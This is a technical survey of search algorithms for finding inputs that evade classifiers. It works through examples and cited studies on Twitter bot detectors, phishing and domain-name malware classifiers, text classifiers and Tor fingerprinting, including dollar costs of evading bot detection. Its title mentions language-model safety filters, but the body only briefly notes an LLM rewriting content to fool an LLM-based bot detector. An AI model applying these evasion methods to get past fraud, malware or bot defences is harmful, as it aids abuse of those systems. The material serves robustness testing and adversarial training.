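# Graph-based search for inputs that evade classifiers, from malware and tabular data to language-model safety filters

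## Searching for inputs that a classifier gets wrong

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, malware and harmless software, or loans to approve and loans to refuse. Most classifiers compute a score f(x) for the input x and compare it with a fixed threshold θ. The score expresses confidence that the input belongs to the class being detected. For example, a malware detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags every program that scores above 0.5 and lets the rest through. Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold, and a higher one reduces false alarms but misses more malware.

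Evasion means changing an input so that a classifier assigns it the wrong class while the input still serves its original purpose. A malicious program that still does its damage but scores 0.45 has evaded the detector above. Much of the research on evasion deals with pictures, which an attacker can alter by amounts too small to see. An attacker can alter programs, table rows and sentences only in discrete steps, such as changing one word or one entry in a form, and can combine these steps in an enormous number of ways. Finding an evasion is then a search problem, and the searches use the same few algorithms whether the input is a social-media account or malware. Testers also run these searches to learn how much effort it takes to evade a classifier and to collect examples for retraining it.

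### Why the methods for images fail elsewhere

A computer stores a picture as an array of numbers. An attacker with access to the classifier can compute the gradient of its error, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value makes the classifier do worse. Adding a small array δ along that gradient often changes the classifier's decision. Attackers usually keep the size of δ, measured by a mathematical norm, below a limit ε so that the altered picture still looks like the original.

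*URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which presents an IBM Research toolkit for testing classifiers on inputs of any kind, describes three obstacles to using gradients to alter inputs such as executables and mortgage applications. First, the gradient can be computed for the feature vector but not for the original input. A malware classifier computes on numbers that represent properties such as file length and imported libraries, and the code that extracts them is not differentiable, so a desirable change in the numbers does not translate into a change in the file. Second, the entries of the vector differ in type. A mortgage application includes both amounts and categories, and a category such as loan type cannot be changed in small steps. Third, the altered object has to work, and a careless change to an executable leaves a file that no longer runs.

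It is hard to define a "small" change to an input. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, describe a fraud detector that looks at the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. There is no good way to decide whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible, and the fraudster cares only about what the change costs. In text, a reader can see any change, so Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, instead require that an edit preserve the meaning, as when "Such an amazing movie!" becomes "Such an extraordinary film".

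### The edit graph

A searcher can avoid these problems by listing the permitted changes and searching among their combinations. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) formalizes this approach. The permitted changes form the edit set, which defines an edit graph whose nodes are versions of the input. An edge runs from x to x′ if a single permitted edit turns x into x′. Each edge has a positive weight ω(x, x′), the cost of that edit, measured in any unit that can be added, such as dollars, hours or the number of edits. The cost of a path is the sum of its edge weights, and C(x, x′) is the cost of the lowest-cost path from x to x′.

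A goal test decides whether a node counts as an evasion. For an input that the detector flags, the test is f(x′) ≤ θ. A tester can also ask for more, for instance a score of at most 0.25 against a threshold of 0.5, to be sure that the evasion is no borderline case. The minimal evasion cost is then

M(x) = the smallest C(x, x′) over all x′ that are reachable from x and pass the goal test.

The quantity predates the graph-based approach. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) takes it from Lowd and Meek's 2005 work on spam, where the cost was a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. The weights can reflect that deleting the link to the product hurts a spammer more than deleting some other word. Lowd and Meek also defined a near-minimal evasion as one whose cost is within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum.

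Putting the constraints into the graph helps keep inputs valid. If each edit keeps a program running, every node the search can reach is a running program. But Eykholt and colleagues leave the definition of new edits to the user, and the resulting inputs are only as valid as that definition. If the edits allow a synonym to change a sentence's meaning, the search will produce "evasions" that the classifier labels correctly.

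A search creates nodes as it reaches them, because the full graph is too large to build. For internet domain names alone, Eykholt and colleagues' formula gives more than 10^98 nodes.

### What the searcher can see

How well a search of the graph works depends on the searcher's access to the classifier. With full knowledge, the searcher has the model itself, including its weights and feature extractor, and can compute gradients or distances to the decision boundary. With score feedback, the searcher submits a candidate and receives its score. With label feedback, the searcher receives only the decision. In the last two cases, each submission is a query, and experiments normally set a query budget, the maximum number of queries the search may make for one input. The success rate is the share of initially correctly classified inputs for which the search finds an evasion within that budget.

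When the classifier returns only a label, every candidate gets the same answer until the first success, so the search has no basis for preferring one to another. The boundary attack avoids this problem by starting from an input that the classifier already gets wrong and moving back toward the original. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) lists it among the methods that need only the classifier's decisions.

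### One procedure, several searches

Kulynych and colleagues and Kireev and colleagues both present the common search algorithms as variants of one procedure, best-first search. It keeps a queue of candidates waiting for exploration and a record of those already explored, and it repeats four steps:

1. Take the best-ranked candidate off the queue.
2. If it passes the goal test, stop and return it.
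3. Otherwise apply every permitted edit to it, rank the results, and add to the queue those that are new or that the search has now reached more cheaply.
4. If the queue has outgrown its size limit, drop the worst-ranked candidates.

The search fails when the queue is empty or the query budget runs out. The named algorithms differ in how they rank candidates and in the size of the queue. In the table, g is the cost of the path so far and h is the estimated remaining cost.

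| Search | Ranks candidates by | Queue size | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost | g | unlimited | returns the cheapest evasion |
| A* | g + h | unlimited | returns the cheapest evasion if h never overestimates |
| Greedy with backtracking | classifier score | unlimited | finds some evasion if a finite graph contains one |
| Beam | classifier score | B | none |
| Greedy | classifier score | 1 | none |

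All the guarantees assume that the query budget lasts.

Uniform-cost search explores candidates in order of cost, so the first evasion it takes off the queue has the lowest cost. It doesn't use the classifier's score, so label feedback is enough, but it has to explore every lower-cost candidate first. Kulynych and colleagues illustrate this with a bot account that has two adjustable features, its age in days and its number of replies. Each can go up or down by one, at most 30 times. This gives at most 61 × 61 = 3,721 distinct accounts, which a search can exhaust almost immediately if it records the accounts it has visited. Kulynych and colleagues instead put the size of the graph at 4^30 and the time to traverse it, at a nanosecond per node, at 36 years, but 4^30 is the number of edit sequences, many of which end at the same account. Exhaustive search does become impractical when more features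 can vary, since fifteen features on the same grid give about 6 × 10^26 accounts.

A* search adds the estimate h to steer the search toward the decision boundary, and it keeps the guarantee as long as h is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining cost. Greedy and beam search offer no guarantee. They rank candidates by the classifier's score, assuming that inputs with lower scores are closer to evading it. Greedy search keeps only the best candidate at each step. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) collected sixteen published attacks on language-processing models, most of them classifiers, into one library, and eleven of the attacks use some form of greedy search.

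Ivgi and Berant give a small example in which the assumption fails. The search edits a positive film review to push the classifier's probability of "positive" below 0.5. The best first substitution lowers it to 0.60 and the second best to 0.65, but both evasions in the graph can be reached only through the second-best substitution. A greedy search commits to the best one and never reaches them. Ivgi and Berant's algorithm uses the unlimited queue, so it can return to the second branch when the first stops improving.

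### Three edits, worked through

An even smaller graph has three possible edits, a, b and c, each with a cost of 1. A searcher may use at most two of them, and their order doesn't matter. The classifier flags any input that scores above 0.5.

| Edits applied | none | a | b | c | a and b | a and c | b and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

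Greedy search queries a, b and c, and picks a, which has the lowest score. It then queries a with b and a with c, and picks a with c, which scores 0.60. It has now used up its edits, so it fails after 5 queries, not counting the original.

Beam search with a width of two also starts with a, b and c but keeps both a and b. In the next round it tries every addition to either. That gives three new inputs, because adding b to a and adding a to b produce the same pair, which a search that stores its results queries only once. The last of the three, b and c together, scores 0.40, so the search finds an evasion after 6 queries.

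Two toolkits that both offer "beam search, width two" can give different results on the same classifier, depending on when they discard candidates. The beam search just described works in rounds, as in the pseudocode of *Searching for a Search Method* (2020). It expands all the candidates it has kept, pools the results and keeps the best B. The four-step procedure above expands one candidate at a time and trims the queue after each. With a queue of two, it would expand a, put both results (0.65 and 0.60) ahead of b (0.80), drop b, and fail as greedy search does. It needs a queue of three to succeed.

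Six queries cover every node in this small graph, so beam search saves nothing over trying every input. In a larger graph with 100 possible edits, of which at most three can be combined, there are 166,750 altered inputs. Greedy search queries 297 of them, and beam search with a width of ten queries at most 2,070.

The example defeats greedy search because b and c have little effect alone but a large effect together. A searcher who picked the first edit at random would choose b or c two times out of three, and would then find the evasion in the next round. Following the score is worse than guessing here, which is unusual. How much a wider beam helps in practice depends on how often edits interact in this way. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the general rule that wider beams find better solutions but take longer. However, Kireev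 and colleagues got the same success rate, to the percentage point, with widths of 1, 10 and 100 on bot and fraud detection, and chose greedy search because it was the fastest.

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing gets out of dead ends by chance. It keeps one current candidate and at each step proposes a random change to it, which may add an edit, remove one or exchange one for another. If the change lowers the score, annealing accepts it. If the change raises the score by Δ, annealing accepts it with probability

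exp(−Δ/T),

where T is a parameter called the temperature. At a high temperature the search wanders almost freely. As the temperature falls, worsening moves become rare and the search turns greedy.

Suppose annealing has reached a, with a score of 0.70, at a temperature of 0.1. Exchanging a for b raises the score by 0.10, and annealing accepts that with probability exp(−1), about 0.37. From b it can add c, which lowers the score to 0.40 and completes the evasion. At a temperature of 0.02, the probability of accepting the same exchange is exp(−5), less than one in a hundred, so a schedule that cools too early would probably miss this route. Part of the benefit comes from being allowed to exchange edits. Greedy search got stuck at a and c, but swapping a for b from there gives b and c, which lowers the score to 0.40 in one step.

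Eykholt and colleagues compared the two kinds of search on a classifier of domain names. Some malware generates long lists of pseudorandom names in order to find its control server, and the classifier, a small neural network with 93% accuracy, tries to tell such names from ordinary ones. The searcher could change up to three characters. On 2,000 names, a beam of width three that tried every edit succeeded on 85%, using 1.24 edits and about a third of a second on average. Annealing, with one second per name, succeeded on 62% and used 2.28 edits. A beam that chose its edits at random managed 23%. On a graph this shallow, systematic search has the advantage, since three edits leave little room for a detour to pay off. The result does not carry over to long sequences of edits, where a beam can fill up with near-copies of one bad start. (Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its trials between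 branches that have scored well and branches tried rarely, is another answer to that problem.)

### What a success proves and what a failure proves

If a search finds an evasion by a path of cost C, then the minimal evasion cost M(x) is at most C. In the example, b and c together cost 2, so M(x) is at most 2. Proving that no evasion has a lower cost requires ruling out every node with a lower cost. Three queries are enough here, because a, b and c are the only inputs at cost 1 and the classifier flags all of them. M(x) is therefore exactly 2. Greedy search made the same three queries before it failed, so its failed run also proves that M(x) is at least 2, but it doesn't show whether an evasion exists at cost 2.

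Chen and colleagues point out that an attack finds an upper bound on the smallest change that fools a classifier. Guaranteeing that no smaller change works requires verification, which computes the exact value or a lower bound. A single decision tree is easy to verify because it divides the space of inputs into boxes, one for each leaf. The algorithm computes how far the input would have to move to enter each box with the wrong label and takes the smallest distance, all in time proportional to the size of the tree. For ensembles of many trees, the kind that people deploy, the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time, and verifiers compute lower bounds instead.

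Some search algorithms are guaranteed to return an evasion at no more than k times the minimal cost, M. If one returns an evasion at cost C, then M lies between C/k and C. Greedy search can have a weaker guarantee. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that for certain neural text classifiers, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best attainable value of the attacker's objective. The proof relies on submodularity, a form of diminishing returns: an edit must never help more after other edits than it would have helped alone. The three-edit example violates this condition, since c lowers the score by 0.05 alone and by 0.40 after b. Greedy search also misses the bound in that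 example, lowering the score by 0.30 when 63% of the best pair's 0.50 reduction is about 0.32. Even where the condition holds, 63% of the possible reduction may not be enough to reach the threshold.

A failed search without a guarantee is weak evidence that a classifier is robust. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (Si and Zhang, 2026) shows this in a neighbouring problem, where a system infers a small program from a handful of input-output examples and an adversary corrupts some of them so that the system infers the wrong program. On tasks where the right program leads its nearest rival by two or three examples, an adversary with two corruptions can succeed. Exhaustive search over the candidate corruptions finds these attacks, and so does a beam search of width 32. Greedy search finds none of them, probably because the first corruption changes nothing by itself and gives the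 search nothing to follow. With greedy search alone, the tasks would have seemed robust. Si and Zhang describe their exhaustive search as exact only for the pool of corruptions that they generated. Similarly, a complete search of an edit graph cannot rule out attacks that use edits outside the edit set.

An attack can also fail because of how it is implemented. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, ran 102 attacks on image classifiers under equal query budgets and measured how close each came to the best result that any of them achieved. One well-known attack scored 90.9% on this measure in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. These were gradient attacks, but the two versions of beam search above suggest that discrete search can have the same problem.

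All these errors make a classifier look more robust than it is. Ivgi and Berant define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted edit, and they note that a search can only give an upper bound on it, so a weak search overstates it.

### Training on the evasions

Once a search can produce evasions, the obvious use for them is to teach the classifier. Adversarial training adds the evasions to the training data with their correct labels and trains again. In the form that Kireev and colleagues use, the aim is to choose the model's weights w so as to minimise

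the largest value of loss(f_w(x′), y) over all x′ with C(x, x′) ≤ ε,

averaged over training inputs x with correct labels y. The search supplies the inner maximum, the worst input that an adversary with a budget of ε can reach. Training supplies the outer minimum.

Eykholt and colleagues found that their domain-name classifier gained more from training on altered names than on altered feature vectors. The original classifier got 19% of altered names right. Training on feature vectors altered by a gradient attack, of the kind used on images, raised that to 29% but cut accuracy on ordinary inputs from 92% to 82%. Some of those vectors correspond to no domain name, so the classifier was learning to resist inputs that nobody could send. Training on altered names raised accuracy under attack to 45% and left ordinary accuracy at 92%, though more than half of the altered names still evaded the classifier.

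The benefit of retraining also depends on when the search is run. The faster option is to attack the finished model once and retrain on the results. Ivgi and Berant tried this on film reviews with synonym edits and raised robust accuracy from 41.2% to 54.3%. Adding eight randomly altered copies of each review, without any search, raised it to 60.9%. Running the search afresh at every training step, so that the evasions target the current model, raised it to 78.9%, but training took 270 times as long.

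The protection is also partly specific to the edits used in training. Morris and colleagues trained a small text classifier against an attack that changes characters. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 45% under that attack, but only from 2% to 13% under an attack that swaps synonyms, and it fell from 77% to 73% on unaltered text.

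## Bot detection: finding the cheapest evasion with A* search

The owner of a Twitter account flagged as a bot can change the account until the detector classifies it as human, for example by posting more replies or switching to another app. Kulynych and colleagues used this case to show that A* search can find the cheapest such change and prove that no cheaper one exists. The proof requires an admissible heuristic h, which a short formula provides for a linear detector.

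### An estimate that never exceeds the true cost

Suppose the detector computes on a vector of numbers, and each edit costs the distance between the vectors before and after it, measured by some norm. Now drop the rule that edits come in discrete steps and let the owner move the vector anywhere. Let r(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point that passes the goal test under this freedom, and let x* be the cheapest evasion in the real edit graph. Then

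r(x) ≤ ‖x − x*‖ ≤ C(x, x*).

The left inequality holds because r(x) is the distance from x to the nearest point in a set that contains x*. The right one follows from the triangle inequality, since a path made of several edits is at least as long as the straight line between its ends. So r(x) is an admissible heuristic. The argument still works if some edits count for more than the distance they cover, because that only raises the right-hand side. It also works with any lower bound on r(x), which helps when r(x) is hard to compute.

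For a linear detector, f(x) = w · x + b, which flags an account when f is above 0, the distance is

r(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖*,

where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. If the cost is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is simply the largest absolute weight. One unit of change lowers the score by at most that weight, so bringing the score down from f(x) to 0 takes at least f(x) divided by it. If the cost is ordinary Euclidean distance, the dual norm is the ordinary length of w.

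A* adds this estimate to g, the cost of the path so far. (The table of algorithms in Kulynych and colleagues abbreviates g to the cost of the last edit. Read literally, with edits that all cost the same, that would be a greedy search without any guarantee.)

### A worked example

Suppose a detector computes f = 2a + b − 4 and an account has a = 4 and b = 3, so it scores 7. Each edit raises or lowers one feature by 1 and has a cost of 1. Dividing the score by the largest weight, 2, gives the estimate h = 3.5. Three edits can lower the score by at most 6, which leaves the account flagged. Four edits are enough, since lowering a to 0 brings the score to −1. The minimal evasion cost is therefore 4, and h is 0.5 lower because it allows fractional edits.

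The starting account has rank 0 + 3.5. Lowering a by one costs 1 and reduces the estimate by 1, so the rank stays at 3.5. Lowering b by one also costs 1 but reduces the estimate by only 0.5, so the rank rises to 4. Raising either feature gives a rank of 5 or more. A* therefore keeps lowering a until it reaches the evasion. It explores four accounts on the way, or seven if it breaks ties badly. Uniform-cost search must explore all 25 accounts within three edits of the start before it can return an evasion at cost 4.

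Now suppose the owner can't change a, and b can't fall below 0. The lowest possible score is then 2 × 4 + 0 − 4 = 4, so no evasion exists. The formula still gives 3.5, because the continuous version of the problem ignores both restrictions. The search can show that no evasion exists only by running out of candidates, which requires an upper limit on b too. Leaving fixed features out of the dual norm works better. The largest remaining weight is then 1, so the estimate rises to 7. Since b can fall by only 3, this shows that no evasion exists without any search.

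The same formula can account for prices. If a unit of a costs $3 and a unit of b costs $1, each dollar lowers the score by at most 2/3 when spent on a and at most 1 when spent on b, so an evasion costs at least $7. When b cannot go below 0, the true minimum is $9.

### The Twitter experiment

Kulynych and colleagues used a 2017 dataset from Gilani and colleagues, in which people had labelled accounts as bots or humans. They kept the 1,289 accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, trained a logistic regression (a linear model) on 1,160, and tested it on the other 129. The model classified 88% of the test accounts correctly, compared with 65% for a random baseline. The searches started from the 41 test accounts that it flagged as bots.

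The detector sorts each of eleven numerical features, such as the number of replies or the age of the account, into 20 buckets and represents each bucket by an indicator that is on or off. Each of six app categories has a pair of indicators. An edit moves one feature to the next bucket up or down, or adds or removes an app. Every edit turns one indicator off and another on, so it has an L1 cost of 2, and half the path cost is the number of changes. Moving a feature by ten buckets has a path cost of 20, although the L1 distance between the original and final vectors is only 2. In such cases the estimate remains admissible but is far too low.

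Getting an account past the detector took 2.2 changes on average (standard deviation 1.6). One account with an initial bot score of 0.88 passed after dropping one category of app and moving up one bucket in favourites. Reaching a "human" confidence of at least 75% took 3.9 changes on average (standard deviation 2.7).

These minima are exact for the edit graph, but the graph lets every numerical feature move in both directions, including account age, which no owner can reduce. Allowing impossible edits can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a real owner might need more than 2.2 changes.

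The 75% goal also requires a different formula. The bot score has to fall to 0.25, which for a logistic regression means f ≤ −ln 3, or about −1.1, so the estimate should be (f(x) + 1.1)/‖w‖*. Kulynych and colleagues' published formula measures the distance to f = 0. For an account at f = −1, which is almost at the goal, it gives a distance about ten times too large. The guarantee may still hold because every remaining edit costs at least 2, but the published proof does not cover this case.

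### How far the continuous measure is off

Researchers usually measure the robustness of image classifiers by the continuous distance r(x). Kulynych and colleagues found that the true minimal cost was up to 26 times this distance for the basic goal and up to 486 times for the 75% goal. They conclude that the continuous measure greatly underestimates the robustness of detectors whose inputs change in steps.

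The direction is right, but the maximum ratio exaggerates the gap. An account that scores just above the threshold is very close to it but still needs one whole edit, at a cost of 2, so a distance of 0.08 is enough to produce a ratio of 26. The gap is much smaller on average. Evasion takes a mean of 2.2 changes, at a cost of 4.4, and the paper reports a mean L1 distance of 2.18 for its dataset, so the typical ratio is probably around two.

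The ratio of 486 is hard to reconcile with the other results. Every account has to lower f by more than 1.1 to reach the 75% goal, so none starts close to it. The 41 accounts need a mean of 3.9 changes with a standard deviation of 2.7, so no account can need more than about 21 changes, a cost of 42. A ratio of 486 would then require a distance below 0.09, which implies a weight of about 13. With that weight, the mean distance of 2.18 would put the average f near 28, but the ten example accounts in the appendix start between 2 and 6. My best guess is that the distance was measured to the wrong boundary, but whatever the cause, the number should not be used as an estimate of the gap.

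### How much work the estimate saves

A* explored up to 32 times fewer accounts than uniform-cost search for the basic goal, and 2 to 31 times fewer for the 75% goal. The time savings were less consistent, and uniform-cost search sometimes finished first despite exploring more accounts. Kulynych and colleagues attribute this to their Python code.

The choice of norm affects how much the estimate helps the search. With L1 costs, an edit costs 2 and the estimate averages 2.18, so it can distinguish a promising account from one that needs a further edit. With Euclidean costs, an edit costs 1.41 and the estimate averages 0.52. With the L∞ norm, which counts only the largest single change, an edit costs 1 and the estimate averages 0.059. An estimate so much smaller than the cost of one edit rarely changes the order of the queue, so A* works through nearly every account at one cost before moving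 to the next, as uniform-cost search does.

Weighted A* gives up some of the guarantee for speed. It ranks candidates by g + εh with ε above 1, which favours accounts close to the boundary, and the evasion it returns costs at most ε times the minimum cost M. Until the search ends, the queue holds some candidate on the minimum-cost path. That candidate has g + h ≤ M, so its weighted rank is at most εM. An evasion's rank is its own cost, and the search returns one only when nothing in the queue ranks lower, so its cost is also at most εM.

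In the experiment this bound was very loose. Setting ε to 5 cut the running time by three orders of magnitude, and every evasion for the basic goal still had minimal cost. For the 75% goal, a few evasions had costs of up to 1.2 times the minimum. When random numbers replaced the estimate, the search returned evasions with costs of up to 11 times the minimum, so the estimate did help the search find low-cost evasions.

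Hill climbing, which here means A* with a queue of one, did as well as weighted A* with ε at 10, though without any guarantee. This is largely because the detector is linear. An edit to one feature changes the score by the same amount whatever the other features are, so no two edits can be weak separately and strong together. Taking the largest score reductions first therefore gives the fewest edits, except where a feature has to pass through a worse bucket to reach a better one. This does not hold for a detector with interactions between features, so hill climbing's good results here are weak evidence of how it would do there.

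### When the graph is too large

The graph for the two-feature bot account is small enough to search without A*, but the real detector's graph is much larger. With six apps and eleven features of 20 buckets each, it can contain up to 20^11 × 2^6 accounts, or about 1.3 × 10^16.

Uniform-cost search stops at the first evasion it finds, usually before examining most of the accounts in the graph. An account whose feature values are in the middle of their ranges has 28 possible edits. At most 418 accounts lie within two edits of it, 28,701 within four and about 12 million within eight. This growth becomes a problem when the cheapest evasion is many edits away. It is also a problem when no evasion exists, because the search must empty its queue before it can report this.

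This detector doesn't require a graph search, because both the score and the number of moves are sums over the features. A tester can list the largest score reduction each feature allows with one move, two moves and so on, then combine the lists one feature at a time to find the largest reduction for each total number of moves. The smallest total that reaches the threshold is the exact minimum, and finding it takes a few thousand additions. In the worked example, the score must fall by 7. Three moves reduce it by at most 6 and four can reduce it by 8, so the minimum is four.

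This shortcut works only when costs are small whole numbers and features are independent. With arbitrary costs, even the linear case becomes a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* shows that discrete attacks in general are also NP-hard, even when the classifier is convex. A* is most useful between the easy case and these hard ones, where edits constrain one another but a good lower bound on the distance is still available.

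### Non-linear detectors

Most detectors in use are not linear, and their exact distance is slow or infeasible to compute. Kulynych and colleagues tried replacing the weights with the gradient of f at the current account, which gives |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖*. This treats the detector as linear around x, so it can overestimate the distance. For example, if f = 9 − (a − 5)² and an account has a = 4, the score is 8 and the slope is 2, so the estimate is 4. But lowering a to 2, a change of 2, brings the score to 0.

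They tested the approximation on a support vector machine with a curved boundary and compared the results with uniform-cost search. All the evasions had minimal cost. The search explored fewer accounts than uniform-cost search, but computing gradients used up the time saved unless ε was above 2. The result is encouraging for that model, but the approximation doesn't guarantee minimal cost, so they needed the uniform-cost results to confirm it.

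If the score can't change faster than a known rate L per unit of distance, L can safely replace the weights, because |f(x)|/L never exceeds the true distance. Neural networks with such a limit are called Lipschitz networks. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), Wu, Wicker and colleagues used A* with an admissible heuristic, alongside Monte Carlo tree search, on Lipschitz networks that classify images. They computed bounds on robustness that tighten as the search runs. But L has to hold everywhere, including in regions where the score changes much faster than it does near x, so |f(x)|/L can be too low to guide the search.

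Better search methods exist for tree ensembles, which are common in fraud and malware detection. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) formulates the search for the nearest evasion as a mixed integer linear program, which a standard solver can solve exactly. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) returns to A* but searches the model instead of the inputs. Its algorithm, Veritas, picks one leaf from each tree in turn and discards any combination that no input could reach. When Veritas looks for the lowest score that the ensemble can produce near a flagged input, g is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far, and h is the sum of the lowest compatible leaf values from the remaining trees. Those trees may not all be able to reach their lowest values on the same input, so h can underestimate what they will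 add to the score but never overestimate it.

Veritas is also useful when it runs out of time, because the best rank in the queue is a lower bound on every score that the ensemble can produce in the region. If that bound is above the threshold, no evasion exists there. Chen and colleagues had computed such bounds by merging trees in groups, but Devos and colleagues point out that each merge takes far more computation than the last, so the method stalls after a few steps. Veritas gave tighter bounds and was orders of magnitude faster. However, its guarantee covers inputs within a given distance, not the lowest-weight path through a graph with arbitrary edge weights.

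### Whether the evasions work on other detectors

An owner who doesn't know the detector can run the search on a surrogate, a stand-in classifier, and hope that the evasions also work on the detector. Kulynych and colleagues took the evasions they had found against the logistic regression and tried them on four other models trained on the same data.

| Target model | Accuracy | Evasions that transfer, basic goal | Evasions that transfer, 75% goal |
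|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 2,000 and 500 neurons | 80% | 49% | 84% |
| Neural network, 20 and 10 neurons | 83% | 38% | 95% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 87% | 74% | 95% |
| Support vector machine | 88% | 73% | 100% |

The evasions with the fewest changes transfer worst, because they stop just past one model's boundary and another model's boundary is slightly different. An extra 1.7 changes on average make the accounts look more like the human accounts in the training data, and most of them then pass every model. The exact minimum for one detector is therefore a poor guide to how many changes an account's owner should expect to need against an unknown one. With only 41 accounts, each account is worth more than two percentage points, so the differences between the models at the 75% goal mean little.

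All five models were trained on the same accounts, and there is reason to doubt that those accounts represent bots in general. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) examined the fuller version of the Gilani data along with ten other collections. A decision tree that applies at most three tests to each account reached 77% accuracy on the Gilani data, nine points below the best published model. A model trained on the other collections reached 58%, or 52% when bots and humans counted equally, where guessing would score 50%. Hays and colleagues conclude that such detectors learn how each collection was put together more than how bots differ from people. The figure of 2.2 changes measures the robustness of a detector of this kind, and the detectors that platforms run in secret could be easier or harder to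 evade.

Detectors have also developed beyond tables of account statistics. *RoBCtrl* (2025) attacks detectors that use graph neural networks to analyse links between accounts, and describes adversarial bots as understudied. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026), the detectors are language models. The accuracy of one, Gemma, fell from 0.89 to 0.5 after another language model, Mistral, rewrote the content with guidance on which features to change.

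### Evasion at market prices

If we only count changes, a new app and a hundred new replies count the same. In another experiment, Kulynych and colleagues instead used the prices of online services, about $2 for a ghost-written tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet. The account's owner could only increase four features: tweets, replies, likes per tweet and retweets per tweet. Uniform-cost search was enough because four features with 20 buckets each give at most 160,000 combinations.

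Evasions existed for 70% of the flagged accounts. The cheapest evasion for each account cost $35.70 on average, with a range of $0.02 to $281.60. For the 75% goal, only 19% of the accounts had an evasion, and the cheapest cost $57.60 on average. Accounts with a bot score above about 0.8 rarely had an evasion.

The dollar figures are lower bounds, and some are probably far too low. The calculation multiplies the increase in a feature by the price of one item, but two of the features are averages. For an account with 50 tweets, raising the average likes per tweet by one takes 50 likes, which cost $1.25, but the calculation gives $0.025. The 30% of accounts without an evasion are not safe, because the priced graph leaves out changes of app, which cost an owner little and appear in all ten example evasions in the appendix to the first experiment.

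*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of exact costs, reports similar results for phishing. It uses uniform-cost search on a standard set of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features with three possible values. The phisher can only make features look more legitimate. A change that takes about a day has a cost of 1, and one that takes weeks, such as building up traffic, has a cost of 4. The graph has up to 3^30 nodes, about 2 × 10^14, but the median search took only 0.3 seconds because the evasions had such low costs. The median minimal cost was 2 for logistic regression, random forests and two kinds of boosted trees. Three features accounted for 78% to 98% of the edits.

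So the low cost of evading the bot detector may not be a weakness specific to linear models. Allagan and colleagues go further and argue that no classifier can do better while low-cost edits remain. Their proof assumes that a given share of flagged sites can evade the classifier with a single edit of the lowest cost, but that share depends on the classifier. Their evidence for the broader claim is the agreement between four models on one dataset, which they acknowledge is dated.

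The models did differ when fewer easy edits were available. With eight features, most of them slow to change, and a ban on making the slowest ones fully legitimate, 17% to 19% of sites had no evasion within a budget of 18 against the three tree ensembles. Every site still had one against logistic regression. The median cost for the remaining sites stayed at 2, so the ban prevented evasion within the budget for some sites without making it harder for the typical one. Greedy search again came close to the exact results. Limited to 50 queries, it overstated the share of sites with no evasion within a budget of 2 by at most eight percentage points on the full feature set.

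Proving that no evasion exists is also useful outside security. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) covers people who want to reverse a model's decision about them by changing the features they can control. Its method lists every feature vector a person can reach and queries the model on each, which shows definitively whether any of them would reverse the decision, for any type of model. The list does not depend on the model, so a tester can reuse it for other models. The method works only when the list is short enough to write out in full.

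### Hiding which website a user visits

In Kulynych and colleagues' last experiment, the classifier belongs to an eavesdropper, and evading it protects the user. The Tor network encrypts web traffic and relays it through several computers to hide its destination. An eavesdropper on the connection can still see the sequence of incoming and outgoing packets, called a trace, and train a classifier to recognise websites from it. This attack is known as website fingerprinting.

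The eavesdropper used a support vector machine that separates visits to 90 censored websites from visits to 5,000 others with 97.8% accuracy. Each edit inserts one dummy packet, incoming or outgoing, between two packets of the trace and has a cost of 1. The classifier's inputs are running packet totals interpolated to 100 points, so the cost of an edit no longer corresponds to a distance between feature vectors, and the admissible heuristic is unavailable. The search used hill climbing on the classifier's score instead.

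It succeeded on all 577 traces, in 0.8 seconds on average. The traces averaged 1,750 packets, and the evasions added 12 dummy packets on average and 52 at most. Existing defences added up to 3,000 packets, and all but one succeeded in only 70% to 80% of cases.

Those defences were solving a harder problem, however, because they have to work without knowing the classifier or the trace, whereas the search had the complete trace and the classifier's score for every candidate. The protection offered by one of them, WTF-PAD, depends heavily on the classifier. *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (Juarez, Imani and colleagues, 2015) reported that it cut the accuracy of the best attack of the time from 91% to 20%, for less than 60% extra bandwidth. *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) reported that it protected only 9%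 of traces against later attacks with deep neural networks. The 12 packets are an upper bound on what an ideal defence would need against one particular classifier, and nobody has shown how close they are to the minimum.

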